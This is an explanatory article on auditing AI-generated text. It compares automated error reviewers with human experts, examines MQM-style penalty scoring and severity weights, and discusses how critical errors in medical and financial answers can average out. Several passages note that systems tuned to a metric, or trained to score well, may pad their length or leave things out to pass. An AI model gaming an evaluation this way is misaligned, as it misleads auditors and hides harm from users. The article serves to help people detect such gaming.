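| WMT's reviewers | 12.3% | 61.9% | 20.6 | 26.6% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 with the GEMBA-MQM prompt | 24.6% | 43.0% | 31.3 | 45.0% | not given |
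| GPT-5.4 with ORBIT's prompt | 51.5% | 46.2% | 48.7 | 74.7% | $85 |
| ORBIT with three models | 60.3% | 45.8% | 52.1 | 82.0% | $1,720 |

In the last version, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each mark the text, and Claude merges their reports. According to the paper's abstract, this costs about 1/20 as much as an expert, but the paper's cost table implies about 1/28. A single model with a good prompt costs far less than this setup and still matched the third expert.

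ORBIT's short prompt contains brief instructions and two worked examples, chosen to cover most error types and severities. Several experts had agreed on how to mark both examples. The quality of the examples mattered. In tests with GPT-5.2 and a longer prompt, adding examples marked by WMT's reviewers lowered F1 from 39.3 to 37.0. An auditor should probably spend expert time getting a few examples right before collecting many.

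The experts kept one advantage, in judging which of two translations was better. When the team used the marks to decide this, the third expert agreed with the other experts 75% of the time, and the three-model version of ORBIT agreed with them 69% of the time.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the difference between the Apple and ORBIT results seems to come from the models and prompts. Both teams used WMT's 2023 data, so their results can be compared on similar texts. In the ORBIT team's sample, the old GEMBA-MQM prompt scored below a second human reviewer, with an F1 of 32.5 against 35.7 in English–German and 35.2 against 42.9 in Chinese–English. ORBIT's single-model version beat the human in both, scoring 39.2 and 50.0. The Apple team gave its models no worked examples, having found that they did not help, turned off reasoning for two of the four, and chose weaker models. When the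 ORBIT team tried its own prompt on DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-235B for the Russian texts, they scored 24.6 and 39.2, below the expert's 45.5. The models in ORBIT are no longer the newest, so current ones can probably do better.

The languages also differed. ORBIT tested English–Russian, a well-resourced pair, and only five other pairs, all between major languages. Its results therefore don't contradict the poor results for Maasai or Egyptian Arabic.

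An automated reviewer's score depends just as much on the human reviewers it is compared with. If it finds an error the human missed, it gets the same penalty as if it had invented one. The ORBIT experts took a median of 14 minutes per segment, while WMT's English–Russian reviewers in 2025 took about 68 seconds. On WMT's English–Italian data, the three-model version of ORBIT found 70% of the errors that people had marked, but only 10.5% of its marks matched one of theirs. ORBIT may have marked too much, or the reviewers too little, and we can't tell which from these figures. In the earlier RATE experiment, Popov and colleagues found that two older automated reviewers covered 81–85% of the errors WMT's reviewers marked but only 33–44% of those professionals marked.

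The remaining explanation is the scoring rule. Suppose a person marks "draw up" and a model marks "draw up constituencies". Perrella and colleagues compare three ways to score this:

- **Exact match** gives 0, because the marks differ.
- **Any overlap** gives 1, because the marks share at least one character.
- **Partial credit** gives 0.48 because the model's mark is too long, as in the earlier span F1 example.

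To test the rules, they made automated reviewers worse. When they lengthened every mark, scores rose under the any-overlap rule, because a longer mark hits more errors by chance. ORBIT's main results use this rule. Under partial credit, the third expert's F1 falls to about 40, still ahead of ORBIT's three single-model versions, which fall to between 35 and just under 40. The models' marks can still be useful, because a person can find the fault inside a mark that is too long. But ORBIT's lead over the experts depends partly on how much precision the user needs.

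The rule in WMT's 2025 contest has a different flaw. It counts characters across the whole text, so one marked paragraph outweighs dozens of wrong words, even though MQM and ESA treat each mark as one error regardless of its length.

Averaging scores text by text can mislead even more. Perrella and colleagues deleted marks at random and found that scores rose when they averaged the F1 for each text. This happens because many translations contain no errors, and a reviewer that marks nothing gets full points for each of those. One entry in the 2025 contest found only about 6% of the errors under partial credit, yet it ranked first of 13 when they averaged by text. It ranked last when they pooled all the marks. Most AI outputs in an audit will also be free of serious errors, so the auditor should pool the marks. Otherwise, a reviewer that finds almost nothing could look like the best one.

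### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Even with better scoring rules, the human marks a model is scored against may be wrong. Suppose a set of answers contains 100 real errors, and a hurried person marks 20 of them. A model marks 80 passages, of which 60 are real errors, including 15 of the person's 20. The model's true precision is 75% (60 of 80), but measured against the person's marks it is 19% (15 of 80). A model and a person may also agree because they share bad habits, as two human reviewers can.

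Planted errors avoid this because the tester knows the answer. *RUBRIC-MQM* (Kim, 2025) built a test from 1,000 Chinese–English translations, about half of them clean and the rest with a planted error. The test marked the words to judge, so the automated reviewer only had to choose a label. GEMBA-MQM, running on the now old GPT-4o, recognized none of the clean translations as error-free and labelled about half of them as major errors. Kim suspects that this was partly because the prompt did not offer "no error" as an option. Replacing the choice between major and minor with a scale with descriptions helped, but the model still recognized only 10–12% of the clean translations.

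A comparison with human marks might have hidden this fault, because people also disagree about which texts are error-free. In 2026, WMT made detecting error-free segments a separate contest, according to the task page at EMNLP (2026), a conference on language processing.

With both planted errors and clean texts, an auditor can also correct the error rate that a model reports:

true rate = (share of outputs flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

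Suppose a model finds 160 of 200 planted major errors, a detection rate of 80%, and wrongly flags 5% of clean outputs. If it flags 12% of the real outputs, the estimated rate of major errors is (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or about 9%. If it wrongly flagged 10% of clean outputs instead, the estimate would be about 3%. The auditor therefore needs enough clean examples to measure false alarms precisely, especially when real errors are rare.

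Planted errors tend to be cruder than natural ones, which weakens the method. A wrong number inserted by a program may be easier to find than misleading advice, in which case the estimated error rate will be too low. Errors that experts confirmed in earlier audits make better test cases if the model hasn't seen them. Planting each serious type of error separately also helps, because a model could detect 80% of errors overall and still miss every omission.

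### Giving people the model's marks

A cheaper way to use imperfect automated reviewers is to let people correct their marks. Almaghout and colleagues summarize two studies of this approach from 2025. Zouhar and colleagues found that people who started from AI marks ended up with 1.6 error spans per segment, compared with 0.5 for people working alone. Skipping segments where the model marked no errors cut the cost by 24%. In a re-annotation experiment, Riley and colleagues found that correcting a model's marks took up to 12% less time than starting from scratch.

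These savings are modest compared with those from a fully automated review, because people still have to read the text. The larger saving also depends on one of the models' weakest skills. If a model wrongly passes a segment, nobody will check it. An auditor who skips the outputs a model has passed should still have someone read a random sample of them.

A further risk is that reviewers anchor on the model's marks, meaning that they accept what it has marked and stop looking for anything else. One reviewer did accept most of the random false marks in the earlier test. The ORBIT team gave experts its reports on another 600 Russian translations:

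| Reviewer | Errors per segment | Major errors per segment | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts working alone | 5.60 | 1.00 | 76.6 |
| The same experts after seeing ORBIT's report | 7.04 | 1.11 | 72.3 |
| Other experts, who saw the report before starting | 6.00 | 1.03 | 74.1 |
| ORBIT's report | 8.09 | 0.78 | 60.2 |

The experts moved towards ORBIT's assessment but did not adopt it entirely. Most of the errors they added were minor. The group that saw the report first marked fewer errors than the group that saw it last. This is some evidence against strong anchoring, though the groups were made up of different people. The experiment did not check whether the added marks were correct or whether anyone overlooked errors that ORBIT had missed.

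It is probably safest for people to mark the text before seeing the model's marks. This saves no time, but it keeps the independent human record the auditor needs to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. If time is short, people can work alone on a random part of the sample and start from the model's marks on the rest. To check whether they are still reading carefully, the auditor can add false marks to the model's and delete a few correct ones.

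### Using one model to audit another

An AI model that audits another may share its blind spots. The four models in the Apple study came from different developers, yet all gave high scores to translations in the wrong kind of Arabic, so a panel of them would have approved those translations. Combining models still helps find more errors, but ORBIT's results suggest that variety accounts for only part of the benefit. A single run of GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 48.7, merging three runs of one model gave 50.8, and merging three different models gave 52.1.

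A more specific danger is that the developer may have trained the audited model to score well with a similar automated reviewer. Developers had tuned some translation systems in WMT's 2025 contest to score well on popular metrics such as COMET. When Lavie and colleagues excluded the systems likely tuned this way, COMET's agreement with human rankings rose from 0.709 to 0.770. They warn against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training. An auditor should therefore ask the developer which models and metrics it used as judges, and choose a different one.

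A model may find an error but grade it too leniently. GPT-5.4 marked 75% of the errors that experts had called major, but it gave only 61% of all the major errors a severity of at least 3 out of 5. For a human expert, the figures were 65% and 54%. In an audit, a person should grade every passage that the model flags as possibly serious and, if there is time, those it calls minor.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from translation. When an answer has no source text to check against, an automated reviewer may miss a false claim because it learned the same falsehood as the model that wrote the answer. The auditor can test for this by planting factual errors in answers from the same subject area and checking how many the reviewer finds without a source. The auditor needs to repeat the test whenever the reviewing model changes.

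## Turning marked errors into a pass or fail score

Whether a person or a model marks the errors, someone has to decide how many are too many. Translation companies usually do this with a formula. For example, the translation software translate5 has a mode in which an AI model only marks errors, and the program calculates the score from penalties chosen by the project manager. If a reviewer deletes a false mark, the score changes, whereas a model that gave only a score would leave the reviewer no marks to correct.

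### Severity levels and their penalties

The table gives an example of each of MQM's four severity levels. The last three come from Prieto Ramos's *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics* (2023), a system for legal translation with similar definitions.

| Severity level | Effect of the error | Example | Default multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None that counts against the translator | The reviewer prefers "begin" to "start" | 0 |
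| Minor | Limited | A plural verb with a singular subject | 1 |
| Major | Serious, or the error is in a very visible place | "Non-profit" for "for-profit" in a legal definition | 5 |
| Critical | Text unusable, or a risk of serious harm | Interest of $870.94 million instead of $870,941 | 25 |

The severity multiplier is the number of penalty points for one error at a given severity level. Lommel and colleagues let companies choose other multipliers but want them to grow exponentially with severity, because the risk does too. An older version of MQM recommended multipliers of 0, 1, 10 and 100, according to *Experts, Errors, and Context*.

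### From penalty points to a score

Suppose a reviewer checks 2,000 words and marks 6 minor and 2 major errors. The client allows 10 points per 1,000 words and wants a pass mark of 90. Every error type has the default weight of 1.

| Step | Formula | Result | With one critical error added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty total | Error count × severity multiplier × type weight, summed over all types and levels | 6 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 16 | 41 |
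| Points per 1,000 words | Penalty total × 1,000 ÷ words reviewed | 8 | 20.5 |
| Raw score | 100 − 100 × penalty total ÷ words reviewed | 99.2 | 97.95 |
| Scaling factor | (100 − pass mark) ÷ allowed points | 10 ÷ 10 = 1 | 1 |
| Calibrated score | 100 − points per 1,000 words × scaling factor | 92 | 79.5 |
| Verdict | Pass if the calibrated score is at least 90 | Pass | Fail |

A major error counts for 5 penalty points whether it covers one word or thirty, so the raw score isn't literally the error-free share of the text, although Lommel and colleagues describe it that way. The raw score is also hard to interpret, because the critical error lowers it by little more than one point and nearly every decent translation scores close to 100.

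The name "raw score" is also ambiguous. Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, note that some teams instead subtract the penalty points per 1,000 words from 100, which would give this sample a "raw score" of 92. The usual formula can give a negative score on very short texts. *LQM* (2026), a research metric with the same multipliers, has a minimum score of 0, so any translation of 25 words or fewer scores 0 if it has a critical error.

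Score calibration makes the score easier to read by rescaling it so that the pass mark falls on a convenient number. Here is the original sample, without the critical error, as three clients would see it. The first and last clients are the legal and technical-help buyers from Lommel and colleagues' paper.

| Client | Allowed points per 1,000 words | Raw pass mark | Raw score | Calibrated score (pass mark 90) | Verdict |
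|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal translation | 5 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 84 | Fail |
| The client above | 10 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 92 | Pass |
| User-to-user technical help | 28 | 97.2 | 99.2 | 97.1 | Pass |

Calibration doesn't change any pass or fail result, but a manager with all three clients only has to remember one passing score, 90. However, the same score now represents different error rates. A 92 means 4 points per 1,000 words for the legal client and 22.4 for the technical-help client. Anyone who publishes a calibrated score for an AI system should therefore also publish the allowed points.

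An auditor also has to choose which words to count. Translation companies usually count the words of the source text, so a wordy translator gains nothing. A chatbot's answer often has no source text, and if the auditor counts the words of the answer, padding improves the score. Two major errors in a 500-word answer come to 20 points per 1,000 words, but the same two errors in a 1,000-word version come to only 10. Counting points per answer avoids this if the questions are similar enough to compare.

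### How many points to allow

The allowed points are the most important part of the formula, and setting them is a matter of judgement. Lommel and colleagues suggest asking the client how many minor errors would still be acceptable in 1,000 words, and how many major ones. In their example, the answers are 10 and 2. These answers are consistent when a minor error counts for 1 point and a major error for 5, since both then total 10 points. If the client would accept 10 minor errors but only one major error, the multiplier for major errors should be 10.

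Another way is to work backwards from past verdicts. One organization in the paper had been marking errors for years, but only as feedback, and its reviewers accepted or rejected each translation on their overall impression. They had rejected some translations with two or three errors and accepted others with twenty. The organization calculated the average number of errors at which work became unacceptable. It then tried several sets of weights and multipliers, chose the set that came closest to that threshold, and tested it on live translations. Reviewers still record whether each score matches their impression.

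This makes the formula reproduce the organization's existing standards, including any flaws in them. If reviewers had always passed fluent translations with wrong figures, such translations would still pass under the new formula. An auditor who tries this with AI outputs should get the verdicts from people who know what the outputs are for. The auditor should also set some verdicts aside to check the finished formula, because agreement with the verdicts used to choose the weights is weak evidence that the formula works.

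Readers can't tell how strict a scoring system is from the pass mark alone. The online tutorial's translation about European electoral law had about 14 points per 1,000 words and scored 96.5 with a pass mark of 90, which implies an allowance of about 40 points. With an allowance of 10, it would have scored 86 and failed.

### What type weights change

A type weight multiplies the penalties for one type of error. In an example from *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage*, one type has a weight of 2, so its two major errors add 20 penalty points instead of 10, raising the text's total from 20 to 30. A client might raise the weight of accuracy errors for a contract, or of style errors for an advertisement.

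If both major errors in the 2,000-word sample were accuracy errors and accuracy had a weight of 2, the penalty total would be 26. That is 13 points per 1,000 words, and the sample would score 87 and fail.

Type weights are easy to misuse because severity already depends on the purpose of the text. A reviewer may grade a wrong date as major because the text is a contract, and a higher weight for accuracy then counts that reason a second time. The weight also raises the penalty for harmless accuracy errors. Leaving the weights at 1 and writing clearer severity definitions is probably better, unless the client wants to discourage a whole type of error regardless of its effect.

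### WMT's weights and how researchers chose them

WMT's weights come from *Experts, Errors, and Context*, where Freitag and colleagues wanted to rank translation systems, not pass or fail a text:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Non-translation (a segment too garbled to mark individual errors) | 25 |

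The researchers set a minor error at 1 point and tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error. For each value, they resampled the data to see how stable the ranking of systems was. A value of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. Minor punctuation errors got 0.1 because they don't change the meaning and software can easily correct them. A missing comma that changes the meaning, as in "Let's eat grandma" for "Let's eat, grandma", is a major error and scores 5 points.

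They left out the critical level because whether an error is critical depends on the text's purpose, which nobody had specified, and because they expected reviewers to disagree about it. Reviewers could mark at most five errors per segment, and five major errors carried the same penalty as a non-translation.

This shows that 5 is a sensible number for ranking systems, but not that a major error does five times as much damage as a minor one. The rankings hardly depend on the exact number. Ordering the ten sets of translations by their major errors alone swaps only two adjacent sets in each of the two language pairs. A pass or fail verdict depends on the number much more. With 10 points for a major error, the 2,000-word sample would score 87 and fail, as it did with the doubled type weight.

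WMT also adds up points per segment without dividing by length. That is fine when every system translates the same segments, but it would be unfair to a chatbot that gives longer answers than its rival. Oddly, a bad translation can also score lower than no translation under WMT (2025), because a segment with six major errors scores −30 and an untranslated one always scores −25.

In 2026 WMT stopped computing its human scores from marked errors. According to EMNLP's page for the score-prediction task, people now mark errors and then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves. WMT still uses a formula only to convert automated reviewers' marks into scores. According to EMNLP's page on error detection, the formula starts at 100 and subtracts 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, with a minimum score of 0. A single major error that covers the whole segment also gives a score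 of 0.

Public institutions have chosen other multipliers. The European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) uses 50, 150 and 1,500, which look large only because the formula divides by characters instead of words. The table rescales each system so that an ordinary minor error counts as 1 point.

| System | Minor | Major | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQM default | 1 | 5 | 25 |
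| Older MQM recommendation | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| WMT 2025 | 1 | 5 | 5 (same as major) |
| WMT 2026, for automated reviewers | 1 | 4 | No such level |
| European Parliament | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| Prieto Ramos | 1 | 3 | 5 or disqualification |

Prieto Ramos also has a "significant" level worth 2 points, and sorts translations into five bands instead of two. Fewer than 1 point per 1,000 words is excellent, fewer than 4 is acceptable, fewer than 7 is borderline, fewer than 10 is poor, and anything higher is unacceptable. The 2,000-word sample would get 6 points per 1,000 words, which is borderline, and Prieto Ramos advises against publishing such a translation without revision. The same sample passed comfortably in the earlier calculation with a score of 92, so a numerical score means little without its scale and pass limit.

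### Why long texts may need a stricter limit

The MQM formulas above are linear, so a client that allows 10 points in 1,000 words also allows 100 points in 10,000. Lommel and colleagues quote a very large buyer of translations who found that, compared with reviewers' impressions, the scores were too harsh on very short samples and too lenient on very long ones. Reviewers might fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation, but they wanted to fail a seven-page sample after three or four, not seven.

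To measure this, Gladkoff and colleagues surveyed quality managers at three large companies. They asked how many minor errors would be acceptable in samples of different lengths, from one page to twenty. The lengths came in random order, and the managers had to answer from experience without calculating. One company's answers were as follows:

| Pages (250 words each) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
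|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errors accepted | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The other two companies had different limits, but their answers also flattened out. Gladkoff and colleagues therefore replace the fixed allowance with a logarithmic curve:

allowed points = a × ln(1 + b × words)

The number a sets the curve's overall level, and b sets how soon it flattens. A manager can calculate both from the number of points a client accepts at two text lengths. For example, if the client accepts 5 points in 1,000 words and 2 points in 250, then a is 3.688 and b is 0.00288.

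| Words | Points allowed by the linear rule | Points allowed by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 7.0 |
| 3,000 | 15 | 8.4 |
| 5,000 | 25 | 10.1 |

With this curve, the two rules stay within 20% of each other only between about 579 and 1,460 words. The score then depends on how much of the allowance the errors use up:

score = pass mark + (100 − pass mark) × (1 − penalty total ÷ allowed points)

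With a pass mark of 80, a 3,000-word text with 9 penalty points fails under the curve, with a score of 78.5, but passes under the linear rule, with 88. The 2,000-word sample from earlier would also change from a pass to a fail. A curve of the same shape that allows 10 points in 1,000 words allows only 14.1 in 2,000, so the sample's 16 points would give a score of 88.6, just below the pass mark of 90.

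### Evidence from 8,000 reviews

Pantcheva's *Rethinking LQE Metrics* analyzes data from about 8,000 actual reviews at the translation company RWS, covering more than 30 languages, all from one project with the same criteria. Each reviewer marked errors and rated the overall quality from 1 to 100. A rating of 80 corresponded to about 15 penalty points per 1,000 words in samples of under 500 words, but only 8 in samples of 2,000 to 4,000 words. Samples with 15 points per 1,000 words were rated 80 if they were small and about 68 if they were among the largest.

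This is better evidence than the survey because the reviewers were rating real texts and did not know that anyone would study the effect of length. However, about 84% of the samples were in a single size group, around 1,000 words, so the comparison between short and long samples relies on the remaining 16%. Pantcheva noticed that reviewers from some cultures gave surprisingly positive ratings, probably because they consider open criticism impolite. If these reviewers rated more of the short samples, that could explain part of the difference.

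Penalty rates are also unstable in short samples. One major error in 200 words gives a rate of 25 points per 1,000 words, but a reviewer who thinks the rest reads well may still give the sample a good rating.

Pantcheva explains the result with the linguist Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle, a theory of how children learn grammar. A child can learn a rule that covers N words if it has no more than N ÷ ln N exceptions. For 100 verbs the limit is 22 exceptions, or 22%, and for 1,000 verbs it is 145, or about 14%. Treating translation errors as exceptions to a rule is a loose analogy, and the tolerated error rate falls much more slowly under Yang's formula than on Gladkoff and colleagues' example curve, by a factor of 1.4 rather than 2.7 between 300 and 3,000 words. The drop in the RWS data, from 15 points to 8, is a factor of 1.9. The data therefore support a stricter limit for longer texts,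 but don't show how much stricter it should be.

### What the curve rests on

The survey provides little evidence for a logarithm in particular. In the answers above, the manager accepted exactly one error per page up to five pages, which is a linear rule, so the flattening depends on three answers about longer texts. Gladkoff and colleagues report that the curve explains 94% of the variation in these answers and a straight line only 4%, but they forced the line to start at zero. A line that can start anywhere explains about 78%, which is still less than the curve but much closer to it.

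Small changes in the answers also have large effects. If the client in the earlier example accepted 4 points in 1,000 words instead of 5, the limit for 3,000 words would fall from 8.4 to 5.9, and if the client accepted 6, it would rise to 11.6. Gladkoff and colleagues recommend using more than two answers where possible. They acknowledge that the survey was small, that it recorded opinions rather than blind judgements of texts, and that the curve may suit major errors less well. They expect it to work for AI-generated text but have not tested this.

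The psychological explanation is uncertain too. Gladkoff and colleagues cite the Weber–Fechner law, which holds that people notice a change less when the starting amount is larger. On its own, this would make readers more forgiving as errors accumulate. The answers fit better with the group's other explanation, that repeated errors wear down a reader's attention, and with Lommel and colleagues' suggestion that early errors make readers alert for more.

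Even a perfect curve would describe only how many errors readers tolerate, not how much harm the errors do. A wrong dose in a twenty-page report is as dangerous as the same one in a short answer. The curve also allows more errors when the same amount of text is split into smaller pieces. With the numbers above, a 1,000-word report is allowed 5 points, while four 250-word answers are allowed 2 points each, or 8 in total.

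An AI audit should set the error limit by the length of one output, because that is what a user reads. Thirty short answers may add up to 3,000 words, but only the reviewer reads them all in a row, so there is no reason to apply the stricter limit for a 3,000-word text. Pantcheva similarly recommends reviewing samples about as long as the texts that users normally see. Gladkoff and colleagues consider any such curve unreliable below about 250 words, and many chatbot answers are shorter than that. The European Parliament uses a simpler rule for short translations and treats any sample under 1,500 characters as if it had 1,500. A 500-character text with one major error then loses 10 points instead of 30, assuming a type weight of 1. This keeps a translator from failing over one slip, but an auditor should not be as lenient with a short answer that gives someone the wrong dose.

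## Where severity weights give the wrong verdict

A weighted score lets clean text make up for a dangerous mistake. This rarely matters in a 1,000-word translation, because one critical error carries a 25-point penalty, which usually exceeds the whole allowance. It matters much more when an auditor applies the same formula to thousands of AI answers.

### Critical errors that average out

Suppose an auditor allows 10 points per 1,000 words and reviews 10,000 answers of 200 words each. That is 2 million words, so the allowance is 20,000 points, or 800 critical errors at 25 points each. The system could give dangerous advice in 8% of its answers and still pass, as long as it made no other errors.

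The score can also favour the wrong system. Suppose one system makes many small errors, while another writes well but gives dangerous advice more often. Each writes 10,000 answers of 200 words, with at most one critical error per answer.

| System | Minor errors | Major errors | Critical errors | Points per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 10,000 | 800 | 2 | 7.0 |
| Polished | 2,000 | 400 | 200 | 4.5 |

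Both pass, and the polished system gets the better score even though it makes 100 times as many critical errors.

Real evaluations show the same problem. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025), translators graded 148 sections of 34 sets of discharge instructions from a Seattle children's hospital. The grades were 1 (harms the patient), 2 (impairs care), 3 (delays care), 4 (unclear effect) and 5 (no effect). Professional human translations into Chinese averaged 4.35, near the safe end of the scale, even though 20 of the 34 documents contained at least one error graded 3 or worse.

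Similar averages can also hide differences between AI tools. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate, which averaged 3.79, 3.60 and 3.50 out of 5. Translators found five potentially harmful errors in the Copilot and Google Translate translations combined, and none in ChatGPT-4's. Each tool translated only four short texts into three languages, and the versions date from 2024, so this is weak evidence about which tool is safer.

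*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models on 10,000 questions, using a severity scale from 0 to 4. It borrowed a measure from earthquake research that describes how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. The models' error rates did not explain 64.5% of the variation in this measure. Two models with the same error rate can therefore differ in how often they make severe errors.

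The best fix is to exclude critical errors from the average and report the share of outputs that contain one. In the example, that share is 1 in 5,000 for the clumsy system and 1 in 50 for the polished one.

### Automatic failure and the size of the sample

Many companies already avoid averaging by failing any translation with a critical error. This works for a single text, because the translator can correct the error and submit the text again. For a whole system, the verdict depends on how many outputs the auditor checks. If a share *p* of all outputs contains a critical error and reviewers notice every one, then for a random sample of *n* outputs:

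chance of failing = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True rate of critical errors | Sample of 100 | Sample of 1,000 | Sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If a single critical error fails the whole check, developers have a reason to test fewer outputs. A system with a critical error in 1 of every 1,000 outputs will usually pass a check of 100, while a system with one in every 10,000 will usually fail a check of 10,000.

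Failing a system for any low score also lets one mistaken reviewer decide the result. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) reported as its main result the share of translations that scored 3 or lower out of 5 in any of five areas. One of 100 translations by Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. A reviewer had objected to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion", but when the term was checked again, it proved to be one of the usual Spanish terms. If the team had failed the system for any low score and had not checked again, the system would have failed because of an acceptable translation.

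False marks become a bigger problem as the sample grows. If reviewers wrongly call 1 harmless output in 1,000 critical, they will make about ten such mistakes in a sample of 10,000, and even a flawless system will almost certainly fail. Some automated reviewers would make many more false marks. In Popov and colleagues' ORBIT experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 marked about six times as many major errors as the experts did.

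A better rule sets a maximum rate of critical errors, such as 1 in 1,000, before sampling and requires a sample large enough to test that rate. A second reviewer should check every critical mark. Each confirmed error still deserves investigation, and sometimes a single error is enough to fail the system. If a chatbot gave a wrong dose because its reference table contains that dose, it will give the same answer to the next person who asks.

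### Systems that choose their own length

One critical error adds 250 penalty points per 1,000 words in a 100-word answer but only 25 in a 1,000-word answer. At 2,500 words it adds exactly 10, so an answer of that length can contain a critical error and pass under the limit used above. Unlike a translator, an AI system determines the length of its output, and if its developer trains it to score well, it may learn to write more.

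The auditor can fix this by counting the outputs that contain a critical error, regardless of their length. The choice of unit affects the result. In Martos and colleagues' Spanish results, the AI and human translations each had errors likely to affect care in 10 of the 148 sections, but the AI's errors were spread over 8 of the 34 documents and the human translators' over only 4. The difference could easily be due to chance, but if it were real, the AI translations would put twice as many patients at risk with the same number of faulty sections. The document is the better unit because each patient reads one document.

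If the auditor counts whole outputs, a system could instead improve its rate by leaving things out, because a short answer has fewer places for an error. The auditor therefore has to count serious omissions as critical errors too. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a test of medical AI in which 29 physicians judged whether possible actions in each case would help or harm the patient. According to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), the tested systems' recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

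### Ranks treated as quantities

A critical error is worse than a major one, but the severity levels don't specify how much worse. The multipliers set that amount, and different multipliers can reverse a verdict. With the older MQM recommendation of 1, 10 and 100, the same marked errors give the clumsy system 9.1 points per 1,000 words and the polished one 13, so the clumsy system now passes and the polished one fails.

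Averaging harm grades has the same weakness. On Martos and colleagues' scale, one error that harms a patient (1) and one with no effect (5) average 3, the grade for an error that delays care, even though neither error delayed care.

An auditor can check whether the choice of multipliers matters by rewriting the penalty total. With the default multipliers:

points = 1 × all errors + 4 × errors that are major or worse + 20 × critical errors

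(Neutral errors have a multiplier of zero, so "all errors" leaves them out.) The numbers 1, 4 and 20 are the increases from one multiplier to the next, and such increases are always positive if worse errors get larger multipliers. Under any multipliers that meet this condition, a system wins if it has fewer errors overall, fewer that are major or worse, and fewer critical ones. The polished system has fewer errors overall (2,600 against 10,802) and fewer that are major or worse (600 against 802), but more critical ones (200 against 2). The winner therefore depends on the multipliers, and the auditor should publish the three counts instead of declaring a winner.

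Some researchers use severity levels only as ranks. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians graded the harm of 259 deliberately bad treatment suggestions on a World Health Organization scale of none, mild, moderate, severe or death. Where two clinicians disagreed, the team kept the more severe grade. This rule requires no assumption about how much worse death is than severe harm.

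### The same error for different readers

Suppose a chatbot gives too high a maximum dose for a painkiller. A healthy adult might take it without ill effects, while someone with liver disease could end up in hospital. If 1,000 people receive this answer and 2% of them have liver disease, about 20 are in danger. A reviewer who grades the error for a typical reader records no critical errors, while one who grades it for the most vulnerable reader records 1,000.

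Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much the reader's circumstances matter. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and personal finance. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for users with profiles written by people who had worked in healthcare or financial advice.

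| Reader | Typical safety rating of the answers |
|---|---|
| Generic user | 5 (safe) |
| Low vulnerability | 5–6 |
| Medium vulnerability, health questions | 4 (moderately safe) |
| High vulnerability | 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

The questions contained no personal details, so the models could not have adapted their answers to the user. In a second experiment, the team added up to five facts about the user to each question. The added facts did not fully close the gap, even when professionals chose the ones most relevant to safety.

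The size of the drop is uncertain because the team did not systematically check the judge's ratings against human ones. A judge given a description of an isolated, indebted user may lower its score whatever the answer contains. But the direction is plausible, and a reviewer who knows nothing about the user probably underestimates the danger to vulnerable people.

The specification should therefore name the main groups of readers, including at least one vulnerable group. If an error could be serious for any reader, reviewers can grade it once per group, and the auditor can report a separate rate of critical errors for each group. Only these errors require extra work.

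### Minor errors that mislead together

An AI system summarizes a company's results for investors in 300 words. It rounds profit growth of 4.6% up to 5%, writes that the company "expects" a contract it only hopes for, and describes two new customers as "several". A reviewer could reasonably call each error minor. At one point each, the errors come to 10 points per 1,000 words, so the summary just passes. But all three make the company look better, and together they might persuade someone to invest.

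After marking the spans, the reviewer should write down what a reader would conclude from the whole text. If the conclusion is wrong, the reviewer adds one error with the severity of that conclusion and links it to the smaller errors behind it. The smaller errors then carry no penalty, so the score doesn't count the same harm twice. Raising the penalty for all minor errors would not solve the problem, because three misplaced commas would lose as many points as three minor errors that together mislead the reader.

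The auditor can also look for a pattern across outputs. If 48 of 50 rounding errors make companies look better, the system probably has a bias that no single summary would reveal.

### Whether reviewers can judge severity

All of these repairs depend on someone recognizing a critical error. The evidence on this is mixed.

The most direct test is *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation* (Al Sharou and Specia, 2022), which lists seven kinds of critical error, including changes to safety information, numbers, negation and instructions. In one of its examples, a Palestinian worker posted "good morning" in Arabic. A machine translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him.

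At WMT the year before, professional translators had shown low agreement about critical errors. Al Sharou and Specia tried again with a smaller set of 100 English sentences from Wikipedia discussions. Three translators per language decided whether each machine translation contained a critical error and, if it did, identified the type of the first one. The agreement figures are corrected for chance.

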